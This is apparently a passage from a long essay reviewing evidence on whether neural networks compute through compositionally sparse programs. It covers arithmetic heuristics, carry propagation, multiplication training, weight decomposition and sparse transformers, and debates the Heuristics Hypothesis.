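Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for passages from the training data and to 16.1% for historical quotations. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but went from 26.1% to 26.3% in computer science. Among facts, accuracy fell most for rare types. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive and barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

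The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 19.0 to 22.8. Reporting each score as a share of the original understates the damage on tasks where a model can guess. A model has a 50% chance of guessing the answer to a true-or-false logic question, but almost no chance of guessing a sum. This could exaggerate the contrast between logic and arithmetic, though it would explain all of it only if the model had been close to guessing on logic before the edit.

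In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, word for word, and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This could mean that the model memorizes its sums, but Merullo and colleagues point out that arithmetic may instead depend on precise machinery that the model rarely uses for anything else. Sums are a small part of ordinary text, so the directions that compute them will look flat on average even if the computation is orderly. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B could well look flat by this measure, even though they are nothing like a table of sums. Exact answers are also less tolerant of small disturbances than most text is.

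The experiment therefore shows that arithmetic relies on specialized weights, which would be true of a lookup table, a bag of heuristics or a set of rotating waves. Measuring curvature on arithmetic problems alone would be more informative. A wave of period 10 contributes to every sum, so its directions should then show high curvature, while a table entry for 226 − 68 would still look flat. A bag of heuristics should fall in between, with broad rules more curved than narrow ones.

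### A table with no shorter description

Counting shows why almost no table of unrelated facts can be compressed by much. Take 1,000 people, each born in one of 50 states. There are 50^1,000 possible tables, so specifying one takes about 5,644 bits. There are fewer than 2^5,634 descriptions shorter than 5,634 bits, and each can specify only one table. So fewer than one table in 900 has a description that saves even ten bits, which is less than two entries need. Real facts are a little more predictable, since more people are born in populous states, but that only reduces the number of bits needed for each entry.

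A network that stores such facts one at a time matches the structure of its target, so no better method is available. Addition is different, because a network that stored every sum would be much longer than one that used digit adders.

Such a table is also compositionally sparse, provided it isn't too large. Suppose each name is a code of 50 bits, and the network stores 10,000 names. Recognizing one name takes 49 two-input ANDs, so recognizing all of them takes 490,000, and combining the results into a state takes at most about 60,000 more two-input parts. The total of about 550,000 parts is very small compared with the 10¹⁵ possible codes. The definition would exclude the table only if the number of names grew exponentially with the length of the code, so that nearly every string of letters belonged to somebody with an unrelated birthplace. Storing facts one by one therefore does not count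 against the claim about targets.

Memorizing facts that have no shorter description is also poor evidence against the claim about learned networks, because training can't find a short program that doesn't exist. Better evidence would be a network failing to use a shorter description that does exist, as happens with the symmetric facts under poor training settings. Rare instances of a pattern are harder to judge. A network that memorized its only photograph of a bobsled from behind may have done as well as possible with one example, and might have learned a rule from a hundred.

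The claim about readability holds up less well. It requires a small number of reused parts, but a lookup table has many entries, and they aren't reused. Each entry might be easy to understand if somebody could isolate it, but nobody could in Pythia 2.8B. Treating the lookup as a black box gives a short and probably correct account of what those five layers do with an athlete's name, but it doesn't explain which athletes they get wrong. The layers get about one in seven wrong when run on their own, and the only known way to find out which ones is to try the names.

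## How a set of rules grows with the length of the input

A table of unrelated facts needs a new entry for each new fact, however it is stored, but some ways of storing sums grow much faster than others. The arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues can't show how many more rules a bag of heuristics needs as the numbers get longer, but we can calculate this for a simple bag.

### Two bags for the same sums

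Suppose a network has to pick out 632, the sum of 347 and 285, from all the numbers below 1,000. One bag that can do this uses the last digit, the remainder after division by 3, and ranges of 30 consecutive numbers, like the bag for subtraction described earlier. It needs 34 ranges. For answers below 1,000,000, the rules for last digits and remainders stay the same, but the number of ranges rises to 33,334.

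Another bag uses only remainders. Dividing 632 by 7, 11 and 13 leaves 2, 5 and 8. The bag has one rule for each possible remainder, or 7 + 11 + 13 = 31 rules, and each rule raises the score of every number with that remainder. Since 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, no two numbers below 1,000 share all three remainders. When the answer is 632, three rules therefore raise its score, and at most two raise the score of any other number below 1,000. Adding the divisors 17, 19 and 23 brings the bag to 90 rules and extends it to every answer below 7,436,429. McCracken and colleagues found small networks doing something similar with approximate remainders.

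| Answers below | Range rules | Remainder rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 33,334 | 90 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10⁹⁸ | 6,328 |

The last row uses every prime from 7 to 257 as a divisor. Each extra digit multiplies the number of ranges by ten, so the number of range rules grows exponentially with the number of digits. The number of remainder rules grows only polynomially, a little more slowly than the square of the number of digits. At three digits the two sets of rules are almost the same size, so finding a bag of heuristics in a model that adds three-digit numbers does not show whether its method is compositionally sparse.

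These counts leave out the work inside each rule. "The sum leaves 5 on division by 11" depends on every digit of both numbers, so it is not a constituent function. A network could build it from small parts by going through each number's digits from left to right, each time multiplying the remainder so far by 10, adding the next digit and taking the remainder on division by 11. For 347 the remainders are 3, 1 and 6, and for 285 they are 2, 6 and 10. Then 6 + 10 = 16, which leaves 5. Two six-digit numbers and six divisors take 72 such steps and six additions. The total is still polynomial, but each rule now contains steps that must be done in order.

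Both bags also require a separate score for every possible answer. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is too small for that once answers reach a million, so the model has to output a long answer in pieces. A network that had computed only the remainders would first have to convert them back into digits, which adds steps, though only polynomially many.

### Working out the carries in parallel

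A bag could instead have ten rules for each column of the answer, one for each digit, which makes 60 rules for a six-digit answer. But the correct digit depends on the carry into that column, which can depend on every column further to the right. The school method handles this by going through the columns one after another.

Carry look-ahead finds the carries in parallel. Each column affects the carry in one of three ways. If its two digits add up to 10 or more, it sends a 1 to the next column, regardless of the carry it receives. If they add up to 8 or less, it sends a 0. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on the carry it receives. Two neighbouring columns together also have one of these three effects, so an adder can merge the columns in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on.

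In 4,567 + 5,438, the columns from right to left add up to 15, 9, 9 and 9. The right-hand pair of columns produces a carry and the left-hand pair passes it on, so the answer has a fifth digit, 10,005. Finding the carries this way takes two rounds of merging instead of four steps, one per column. A thousand columns take ten rounds, with at most ten merges per column. Each merge has two inputs with three possible values each, so one table of nine cases covers every merge. This method, carry look-ahead, is exact, highly parallel and compositionally sparse.

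Small transformers trained only on addition seem to learn something similar. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer of a two-layer network mostly adds the digits in each column, while the second determines which columns need a carried 1 and adds it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) followed carries through long runs of columns that each add up to 9, as in 555555555 + 444444448. The networks first work out whether each column produces a carry by itself, then resolve the runs. Swapping only the carry that determines a digit changed that digit and no others.

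A method of this kind can also have a limit that tests are unlikely to reveal. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote addition directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, without training them. One of the circuits uses 330 neurons and 90 attention heads to combine the effects of neighbouring columns. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, yet all ten finished versions solved every test problem at every length up to 30 digits.

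They can still fail because each combines only a limited number of columns. Depending on the version, a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9 can produce a wrong answer. Random numbers rarely contain such runs. A test of 3,000 problems, 100 at each length, would contain on average about 0.3 problems with a run of five or more. A version with this flaw would therefore usually get the perfect score.

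### Shortcuts through long procedures

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) generalized the idea behind carry look-ahead. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to each. School addition is an example, with the carry as its state. Following an automaton one symbol at a time takes T steps for T symbols, but merging the effects of neighbouring symbols takes only about log T rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for every automaton, with a width that doesn't grow with T.

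For many automata, the number of layers needn't grow with T. An automaton that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of ones can be replaced by a layer that counts the ones and checks whether the count is odd. Carries allow a similar shortcut, because the carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9. The general construction combines counters and memory cells, and can be enormously wide for automata with many states. For some automata, such as one that tracks the order of five shuffled objects, no solution with a fixed number of layers exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

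Training can find these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The training data contained at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so memorization could not have produced this accuracy.

But accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences. It also fell at the original length when the sequences contained unusually many or few ones. The likely reason is that the network counts the ones correctly but has only memorized which counts are odd. If sequences of 100 with 80 ones were rare in training, the network may misclassify 80 as odd.

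Such a network contains a small lookup table, which needs 101 entries for sequences of 100 symbols and 201 for sequences of 200. A network can therefore fail on longer inputs even though the number of rules it would need grows only in proportion to the length. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out the state after each symbol and to give more weight to recent symbols, the networks remained accurate on longer sequences.

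### Multiplication without written steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network wrote the product digit by digit, starting with the units, without writing out intermediate steps. It got 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the products, and a 12-layer network did no better.

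The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the product first, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in the middle. The middle digits depend on more of the calculation. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on the four products of digits in its column, plus a carry that depends on six products further right.

The same small architecture got every test product right when it was trained differently. Bai and colleagues first included the written working in the examples (for 12 × 34, this is 48 + 360), then removed a few more tokens on each pass through the data until none was left. In the resulting network, first-layer attention heads each combine two digits and store the result at an earlier position in the text. Second-layer heads then collect the products that a given column needs. Another network was trained without any written working,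 but had to predict the running total for each column as well as the answer, and it reached 99% accuracy.

So a two-layer network can hold a compositional method for this task, but ordinary training didn't find it. That counts against the claim about learned networks, at least here, but doesn't affect the claim about targets. The failure isn't universal, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), three small networks that wrote no intermediate steps got 78%, 80% and 89% of products right when the digits were spaced apart and the training data contained enough examples with many carries. With intermediate steps written out, the model reached 100%.

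The clearest evidence about the target function comes from *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026). Wei laid out the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied every tested pair correctly, including pairs of 4,096-bit numbers. For n-bit numbers, the grid has 2n² cells and needs about n updates, so the calculation applies one small rule roughly 2n³ times. Multiplication is therefore compositionally sparse, even though some networks learn it badly.

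The input format and the training made the task much easier for Wei's network. The grid already contained the pairwise products, arranged so that each rule's inputs were adjacent, and training supplied the correct next state at every step. Other architectures, including a transformer, learned single steps perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat them.

An earlier study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), suggested that transformers don't learn such procedures and instead largely match pieces of calculations they have seen. Dziri and colleagues represented multiplication as a graph of intermediate results and checked how often each part of the graph, with the same values, had occurred in the training data. Correct answers contained more parts that were common in training than incorrect answers did. But a partly learned procedure could also produce this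 correlation, since a network would presumably be more reliable on steps it saw more often in training. Current models also do much better on long products, at least when they can write out the intermediate steps.

### Longer sums in current models

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two numbers of the same length, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, but reasoning models can work through a problem before they reply, so the results mix answers with and without written steps. Every model without tools fell well below 100% accuracy on long numbers. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, and made mistakes only when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result.

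Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. In a close carry error, a digit is wrong by one because the model carried when the column to its right added up to 9, or didn't carry when it added up to 10. Together they accounted for 88% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Close carries were much more common than other carrying errors. We would not expect a table of one-digit sums to fail more often at 9 and 10 than at 4 or 17. A rough estimate of whether a column exceeds 9 would fail at 9 and 10, so these errors suggest that something like a heuristic decides the carry.

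The errors were also largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it solves a problem with n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues set p for each model using problems with 15 close carries, and the formula then predicted well, though imperfectly, where the first error would occur. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so with p = 1% a model would solve 82% of 100-digit sums but about 13% of 1,000-digit ones. Its accuracy would fall exponentially with length even though it used the same few rules at every length.

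Misalignments come instead from how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so when the number of digits isn't a multiple of three, the last group has only one or two digits and the model has to line up groups of different sizes. This is why GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes when they can write out their reasoning. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten of them on 31 October 2026, with 20 problems at each length. The table shows how many of the 20 some of them solved:

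| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Many of the failures are weak evidence about arithmetic ability because the model ran out of space for its answer. At 1,000 digits, this happened in 8 of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures and 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished all their replies, so their failures were wrong answers.

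Sums with long chains of carries aren't necessarily the hardest either. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model got 97 to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 66 to 74% when the digits looked as if they would produce a long chain but didn't. A model that worked reliably from right to left should find the second kind no harder. These results pool direct answers with answers that include written reasoning, so they don't show which kind of answer the misleading digits affect.

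### Does writing out the steps make a problem sparse?

In *Position*, Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that chain-of-thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps, helps because it splits a compositionally sparse problem into small parts that a model can learn one by one. They suggest that at each step the model in effect selects a simple function, applies it to the few earlier tokens that matter, and adds the result to the text, where the next step can use it. But predicting the final answer at once is a "dense problem" that is hard or impossible to learn.

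The multiplication experiments support the part of the conjecture about learning. Bai's network failed when trained only on questions and answers, and succeeded when training also supplied the intermediate results. After that training, it gave the right answers without writing any steps, so a problem isn't dense just because a network can solve it that way. By the definition in *Position*, the function from two numbers to their product is compositionally sparse whether or not the network writes out the steps. The conjecture makes more sense as a claim about which methods training can find.

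It also leaves out the difficulty of putting the parts together. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B to multiply numbers of four to six digits by a single digit, writing out every step. They first trained it on four subtasks: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, extracting a digit from a given position, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. It scored at least 99% on each. After training on the whole procedure, it reached the right product in only 42.1% of cases. Without the subtask training, it did so in 13.5%.

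If each digit needs one of each subtask and errors are independent, those accuracies imply about 91% accuracy on a five-digit number. So mistakes on individual subtasks explain little of the failure. Training on the whole procedure may have weakened some of the earlier skills. The model also tended to stop early, and the researchers had to prompt it repeatedly to continue. They tested the same lengths as in training, so the study doesn't show how the model handles longer numbers.

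Each small step in a written calculation needs only a few inputs, but the model has to find them in a text that keeps getting longer. A misalignment is a failure to find them. A better layout helps, within limits. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a small GPT-2 trained on sums of up to six digits got 30% of new sums of that length right in plain text and 99.5% in a format organized by columns. Accuracy in the column format fell to 58% with one or two more digits and to 1.4% with three or four more.

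Mohsenvand went further and had a program find the inputs instead of the model. In Sketchpad, an ordinary program gives a small model one column at a time, writes down the digit and carry that the model returns, and moves to the next column. There are 242 possible columns, essentially the 200 cases of a digit adder plus those with blanks, and the trained model got all of them right. Mohsenvand proved that this is enough to add numbers of any length, provided the program works correctly. The network therefore needs no additional rules for longer numbers, but it depends on the program to apply its rules in the right places.

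### What a failure on longer inputs shows

A network that adds six-digit numbers but fails on ten-digit ones has not learned an algorithm for addition, which would work at any length. This failure is not evidence against the claim that target functions are compositionally sparse, since the digit adders show that addition is.

The failure also doesn't establish that the network's rules would multiply tenfold with every digit, because only one of the explanations considered here involves exponential growth. In that explanation, the bag lacks the ranges for larger answers, so it should fail on nearly all of them, including sums without carries. If the network instead combines only five columns at a time, it should fail on long runs of 9s and do well on most other sums of the same length. Small independent errors would lower accuracy steadily as the numbers grow, while a network that misreads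 its tokens may do better at some lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

Mohsenvand proved that when a model can read its own earlier steps, as in chain-of-thought, passing any finite set of tests, including tests on longer inputs, doesn't guarantee that it is right at every length. A more direct way to measure how the set of rules grows would be to train networks at each length from three to six digits and count the separate rules each one uses. McCracken and colleagues did something close to this for modular addition, and found that the number of frequencies in most networks grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits in the modulus.

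## The argument against the hypothesis, premise by premise

Llama 3 8B subtracts with thousands of overlapping rules, OthelloGPT checks for more than a thousand patterns to find legal moves, and Pythia 2.8B apparently stores athletes' sports one by one. A critic of compositional sparsity could turn such cases into an argument:

1. Trained networks solve some tasks with many parallel heuristics or with stored cases.
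2. Solutions of this kind are not sparse compositions.
3. The compositional sparsity hypothesis predicts that networks' solutions are sparse compositions.
4. So these cases count against the hypothesis.

The conclusion follows only if "sparse composition" means the same thing in both premises that use it. In the formal definition, "sparse" means that each part has few inputs. The number of parts is a different property, though it may make a bag of 3,200 rules seem far from sparse.

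What would count as a counterexample also depends on which claim the critic is attacking:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| About targets | A task worth learning that no polynomial number of small parts can compute |
| About learned networks | A network that handles cases one by one although training could have found a shorter method |
| About readability | A network whose parts are too many, too rarely reused or too obscure for a person to follow |

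The argument fails against the claim about targets, because that claim concerns tasks and doesn't predict how any particular network will solve them. Addition, for example, breaks down into digit adders whether or not Llama uses them.

The argument is more likely to succeed against the claim about learned networks, because that claim is about what training builds. The critic can ignore the formal definition when arguing against the claim about readability, and only has to show that nobody could understand the parts.

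### Whether neurons are the right parts

Defenders of the program synthesis view object to the first premise. Researchers found most of these heuristics by labelling single neurons, but a program inside a network doesn't have to be organized by neuron. If the network spreads each variable over many neurons, each neuron will contribute to several unrelated computations and look messy. On this view, failing to find a clean program with current tools is weak evidence that there isn't one. InceptionV1 and the modular addition networks were readable because unusual constraints, such as few connections per neuron or strong weight decay, happened to make their programs recognizable to people.

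Defenders often cite *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

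The chip is organized at every level, with transistors forming logic gates, gates forming adders, and adders forming part of the arithmetic unit. Yet a standard experiment produced a list of specialized parts that has little to do with this organization. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might conclude from the list that it contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two bits, that some games need and others don't.

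So a system can look messy and still be running a hidden program. But the chip has a hierarchy because engineers designed one, and the study can't show whether gradient descent produces anything similar.

The comparison also fits the arithmetic studies less well than it fits interpretability in general. Jonas and Kording write that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Nikankin and colleagues did study one operation at a time, and their labels helped predict which neurons would matter for a given problem. By contrast, Jonas and Kording's label "Donkey Kong transistor" probably wouldn't help predict which transistors matter in a game they hadn't tested.

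The defenders' reply also limits how much support they can draw from clean results. Suppose an attempt to decode a network ends in either a clean program or a mess. If a mess is equally likely whether or not the network has learned a program, then a clean result is also equally likely either way, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Defenders therefore can't treat modular addition as strong evidence for their view while giving the messy cases no weight. They can say that a mess is only slightly more likely without a program, but then each of the many messy results counts slightly against them.

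Their reply is easier to test when stated as a prediction about units. If neurons are the wrong units, better ones should be fewer or simpler.

### Finding parts in the weights

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) look for parts in a network's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one pattern from a vector and writes one fixed vector. Unlike a neuron, a piece can spread over a whole layer. For each input, small helper networks predict which pieces the original network needs. The output should stay the same when the method scales down the other pieces by random amounts. A penalty keeps the number of needed pieces low.

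The researchers tested the method on toy networks small enough for them to check the results. One network had 50 neurons and learned 100 separate functions, each of a single input. It used several neurons for every function and every neuron for several functions, so a neuron-by-neuron description would have been hard to follow. The method split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. It split the weights leading out of them into 50 pieces that the network used all together, which the researchers interpret as one mechanism that can't be divided further.

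This partly supports the defenders, because neurons were the wrong units and a tidy description existed. But that description still contains 100 functions working in parallel, since the task was to compute them. Better units can make the description of each function cleaner without reducing the number of functions.

The number of parts also depends on the method. An earlier technique divided the outgoing weights of the same network into 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen setting. Their own method also divides those weights into roughly one part per function if the penalty is too high. They weren't sure which answer to expect before running the experiment, even for a network this small.

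Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version removes unneeded pieces at random and also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. They allowed the method up to 38,912 pieces, and it used about 10,000. At each position in a text, the model needs 205 of these on average, or 2.1%. Halving the limit, or raising it up to fourfold, hardly changed how many pieces the method used, so the total probably reflects something about the model rather than the limit.

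People can describe the role of many of the pieces. One responds to the word "it", and several respond to the first character of an emoticon. Braun and colleagues got the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces by changing the output of one of the emoticon pieces, although they had picked an example that looked easy.

However, the list of about 10,000 pieces isn't much shorter than a list of the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, though the pieces also cover the attention layers. The method's contribution is that only a small fraction of the pieces matter at any one time.

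### Six parts or 150

The model continues "The princess lost" with "her", giving it a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction with all the others removed, and found that six were enough. Some of the six move information about the princess's gender to the next word, and the others detect a verb that is likely to come before a pronoun. On their own, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model.

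The six pieces look like a short, readable program, but they failed a stricter test in which any mixture of the other pieces could stay switched on. In the worst mixture the search found, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Even with a set of 150 pieces chosen to withstand this test, the probability fell to 0.443. According to Braun and colleagues, the six pieces promote the right word but can't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words.

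The pattern was similar for other prompts. "The prince lost" needed 160 pieces under the strict test and six under the lenient one. Of the 150 pieces for the princess prompt, 95 appeared again at the same positions. Closing the bracket in "< u , v" needed 158 pieces under the strict test and 14 under the lenient one.

Braun and colleagues believe that much circuit research has used lenient tests that make networks look simpler than they are. If they are right, this bias favours the compositional sparsity hypothesis, since a researcher who ran only the lenient test would have reported a program with six parts.

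A test can also be too strict, since the search may exploit random interference between pieces that never matters in normal use. Braun and colleagues don't know how much robustness to demand. The decomposition is incomplete. When only the pieces marked as needed are active, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. There is also no principled way to measure how simple a piece is, so nobody can yet say exactly how far this model meets the "simple parts" condition in the claim about learned networks.

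### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. They checked the circuits by replacing the rest of the model with its average, the kind of test that Braun and colleagues consider too lenient. The true circuits may therefore be larger, though the comparison used the same test for both kinds of model.

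One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks the type of a variable. It first copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type, and later uses the name to find that place again.

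A third circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look like a flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make errors.

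This method doesn't fit either side of the argument well. It consists of a few ordered steps, and people can read it well enough to predict its mistakes, but it fails on part of its domain, so it isn't an algorithm in the sense used here. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method in a less readable form. That would support the defenders' reply for this task, although similar mistakes are only indirect evidence of a similar mechanism.

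Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted them by hand. Sparser models of the same total size were worse at predicting code, and the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, unlike in ordinary models.

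These results show that a transformer can do some tasks with few, simple parts, and that training can find such solutions when the network is forced to be sparse. The claim about learned networks concerns ordinary training, which doesn't force sparsity. Poggio predicted that the MLP layers of ordinary transformers are already close to sparse. If so, forcing them to be sparse should reduce their ability only slightly, so the observed loss of ability is mild evidence against the prediction. It is only mild because sparse networks are also very inefficient to train.

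Better units have so far made the parts cleaner, and weight-sparse training has made circuits smaller. But the best available decomposition of the ordinary language model still contains many parts that work in parallel. The first premise therefore still holds, though it no longer depends on treating neurons as the parts.

### Whether a sum of rules is a sparse composition

The second premise conflicts with the formal definition. Adding up 3,200 rules takes 3,199 additions with two inputs each. The whole bag is therefore compositionally sparse if every rule is a small function or a composition of small functions, and the number of rules grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

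This objection is correct, but the same neurons with random weights would pass the test too, because their calculations also break down into operations on two numbers. This structure comes from the architecture, and the claim about learned networks excludes structure of that kind.

One could instead count inputs in meaningful variables, such as digits or whole numbers. If the variables are digits, only some of the rules have few inputs. For 226 − 68, the rule "the answer ends in 8" depends on two digits, while "the answer is between 150 and 180" can depend on every digit of both numbers. If the variables are whole numbers, as they are for Llama 3 8B, every rule has two inputs, but so does the complete subtraction table, which then counts as a single constituent function.

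Critics who say that a bag of heuristics isn't sparse probably mean that it needs a long description. In that sense, the premise is true of some networks and false of others. One short formula generates all the neurons in a modular addition network, whereas a table of unrelated facts has no short description. Nobody knows whether the rules in Llama 3 8B have one. Some come in regular families, such as those for the ten possible last digits, and the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that at least part of that model's addition has a short description.

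A program's length also depends on the machine that runs it. A computer can store one instruction and repeat it a thousand times. An ordinary transformer needs a new copy of any step it repeats in a later layer, so the school method is short when written as code but could be long when written as weights. For such a network, many parallel rules might be the shortest program available. This would make the arithmetic cases consistent with a preference for short programs, but the explanation is too convenient to accept until somebody measures the lengths.

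### What the hypothesis predicts about training

The third premise is false if the hypothesis is just the theorem that efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse. The theorem guarantees that a sparse composition exists, but training may not find it. For example, nine two-input functions are enough to compute whether ten particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits from 100, and a learner that has found only nine of the ten bits still does no better than guessing on random inputs. A network that memorized its training examples on this task would be compatible with the theorem.

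The premise does apply to the claim about learned networks, but how much it predicts depends on how strongly one states the claim. A strong version is that training finds a short program whenever the network has room for one. Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments refute this, because ordinary training failed to find a method that the same two-layer architecture could implement.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is that training favours short programs among those it can reach by gradual improvement. A network's failure to learn multiplication is consistent with this version if the method could not be reached gradually. Training the network to predict running totals may then have made it reachable. But the same reasoning could explain away almost any failure. The weaker version is testable only if we can work out which programs are reachable before looking at what the network learned.

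Some defenders hope to define which program a network is running by studying how freely its weights can vary without changing what the network does. If a neuron never fires, for example, changing the weights on its output has no effect, so a large network can behave like a smaller one. Simpler programs should leave more weights free, and gradient descent tends to get stuck in regions where many weights are free. This approach could make simplicity measurable, but it doesn't yet provide the definition.

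The readability claim is that a network's parts are few, reused and clear. This doesn't follow from the theorem or from program synthesis. A list of 3,200 neurons, or a lookup that nobody can take apart, is evidence against the claim.

### The Heuristics Hypothesis

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* draws a much broader conclusion from the same cases. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network has learned from its training data, which could be a logical operation, a bit of arithmetic or a lookup. For example, one heuristic adds 5 to the signal for "dog" when the signals for dog ears and a dog snout are both present.

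The essay proposes that such heuristics are "all there is". On this view, networks may well plan, search or model the world, but they do so using heuristics, and they generalize by combining familiar heuristics in unfamiliar ways. The essay also suggests, more tentatively, that heuristics are "all you need", meaning that learning more of them, and more ways of combining them, would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence and surpass it.

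The essay describes a composition of small functions rather than an unordered bag, because later heuristics use the results of earlier ones, so it fits compositional sparsity even though it sounds like the opposite. Someone who accepts this account should reject the second premise of the critic's argument. The account still differs from the program synthesis view, mostly over program length. Under the program synthesis view, training should prefer short programs, while the heuristics view allows enormous ones.

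The essay suggests that explaining a single run of a model might take between 1,000 and a million heuristics. The decomposition by Braun and colleagues offers a rough check on that range. It uses 205 pieces per position, or about 1,000 for a five-token prompt, and their model is tiny by current standards. The counts aren't quite comparable, because each piece covers only part of one weight matrix and a heuristic may need several pieces.

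The author admits that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of heuristics can account for any computation. The author proposes the more testable claim that people will be able to understand the pieces and how they fit together, probably with help from AI.

Critics have answered that this doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis. A computer built from logic gates isn't easy to understand, even though each gate is. In the chip study, Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a single type of transistor with a known function, but the methods they tried still didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

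The author replied that explaining one output might not require understanding very many heuristics at once. That may be true of some outputs, but for the word "her" in a small model, the strict test left 150 pieces, and Braun and colleagues didn't try to explain them all.

The critics also suggested turning the idea into a real hypothesis by setting limits in advance. For instance, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five earlier ones, or a model might contain fewer than 50 layers of them. A researcher could then find a network that breaks the limit. But the first limit is almost exactly the definition of a constituent function, which depends on a small, fixed number of variables. Once the heuristics view is this precise, it is nearly the same claim about a network's structure as compositional sparsity.

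### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

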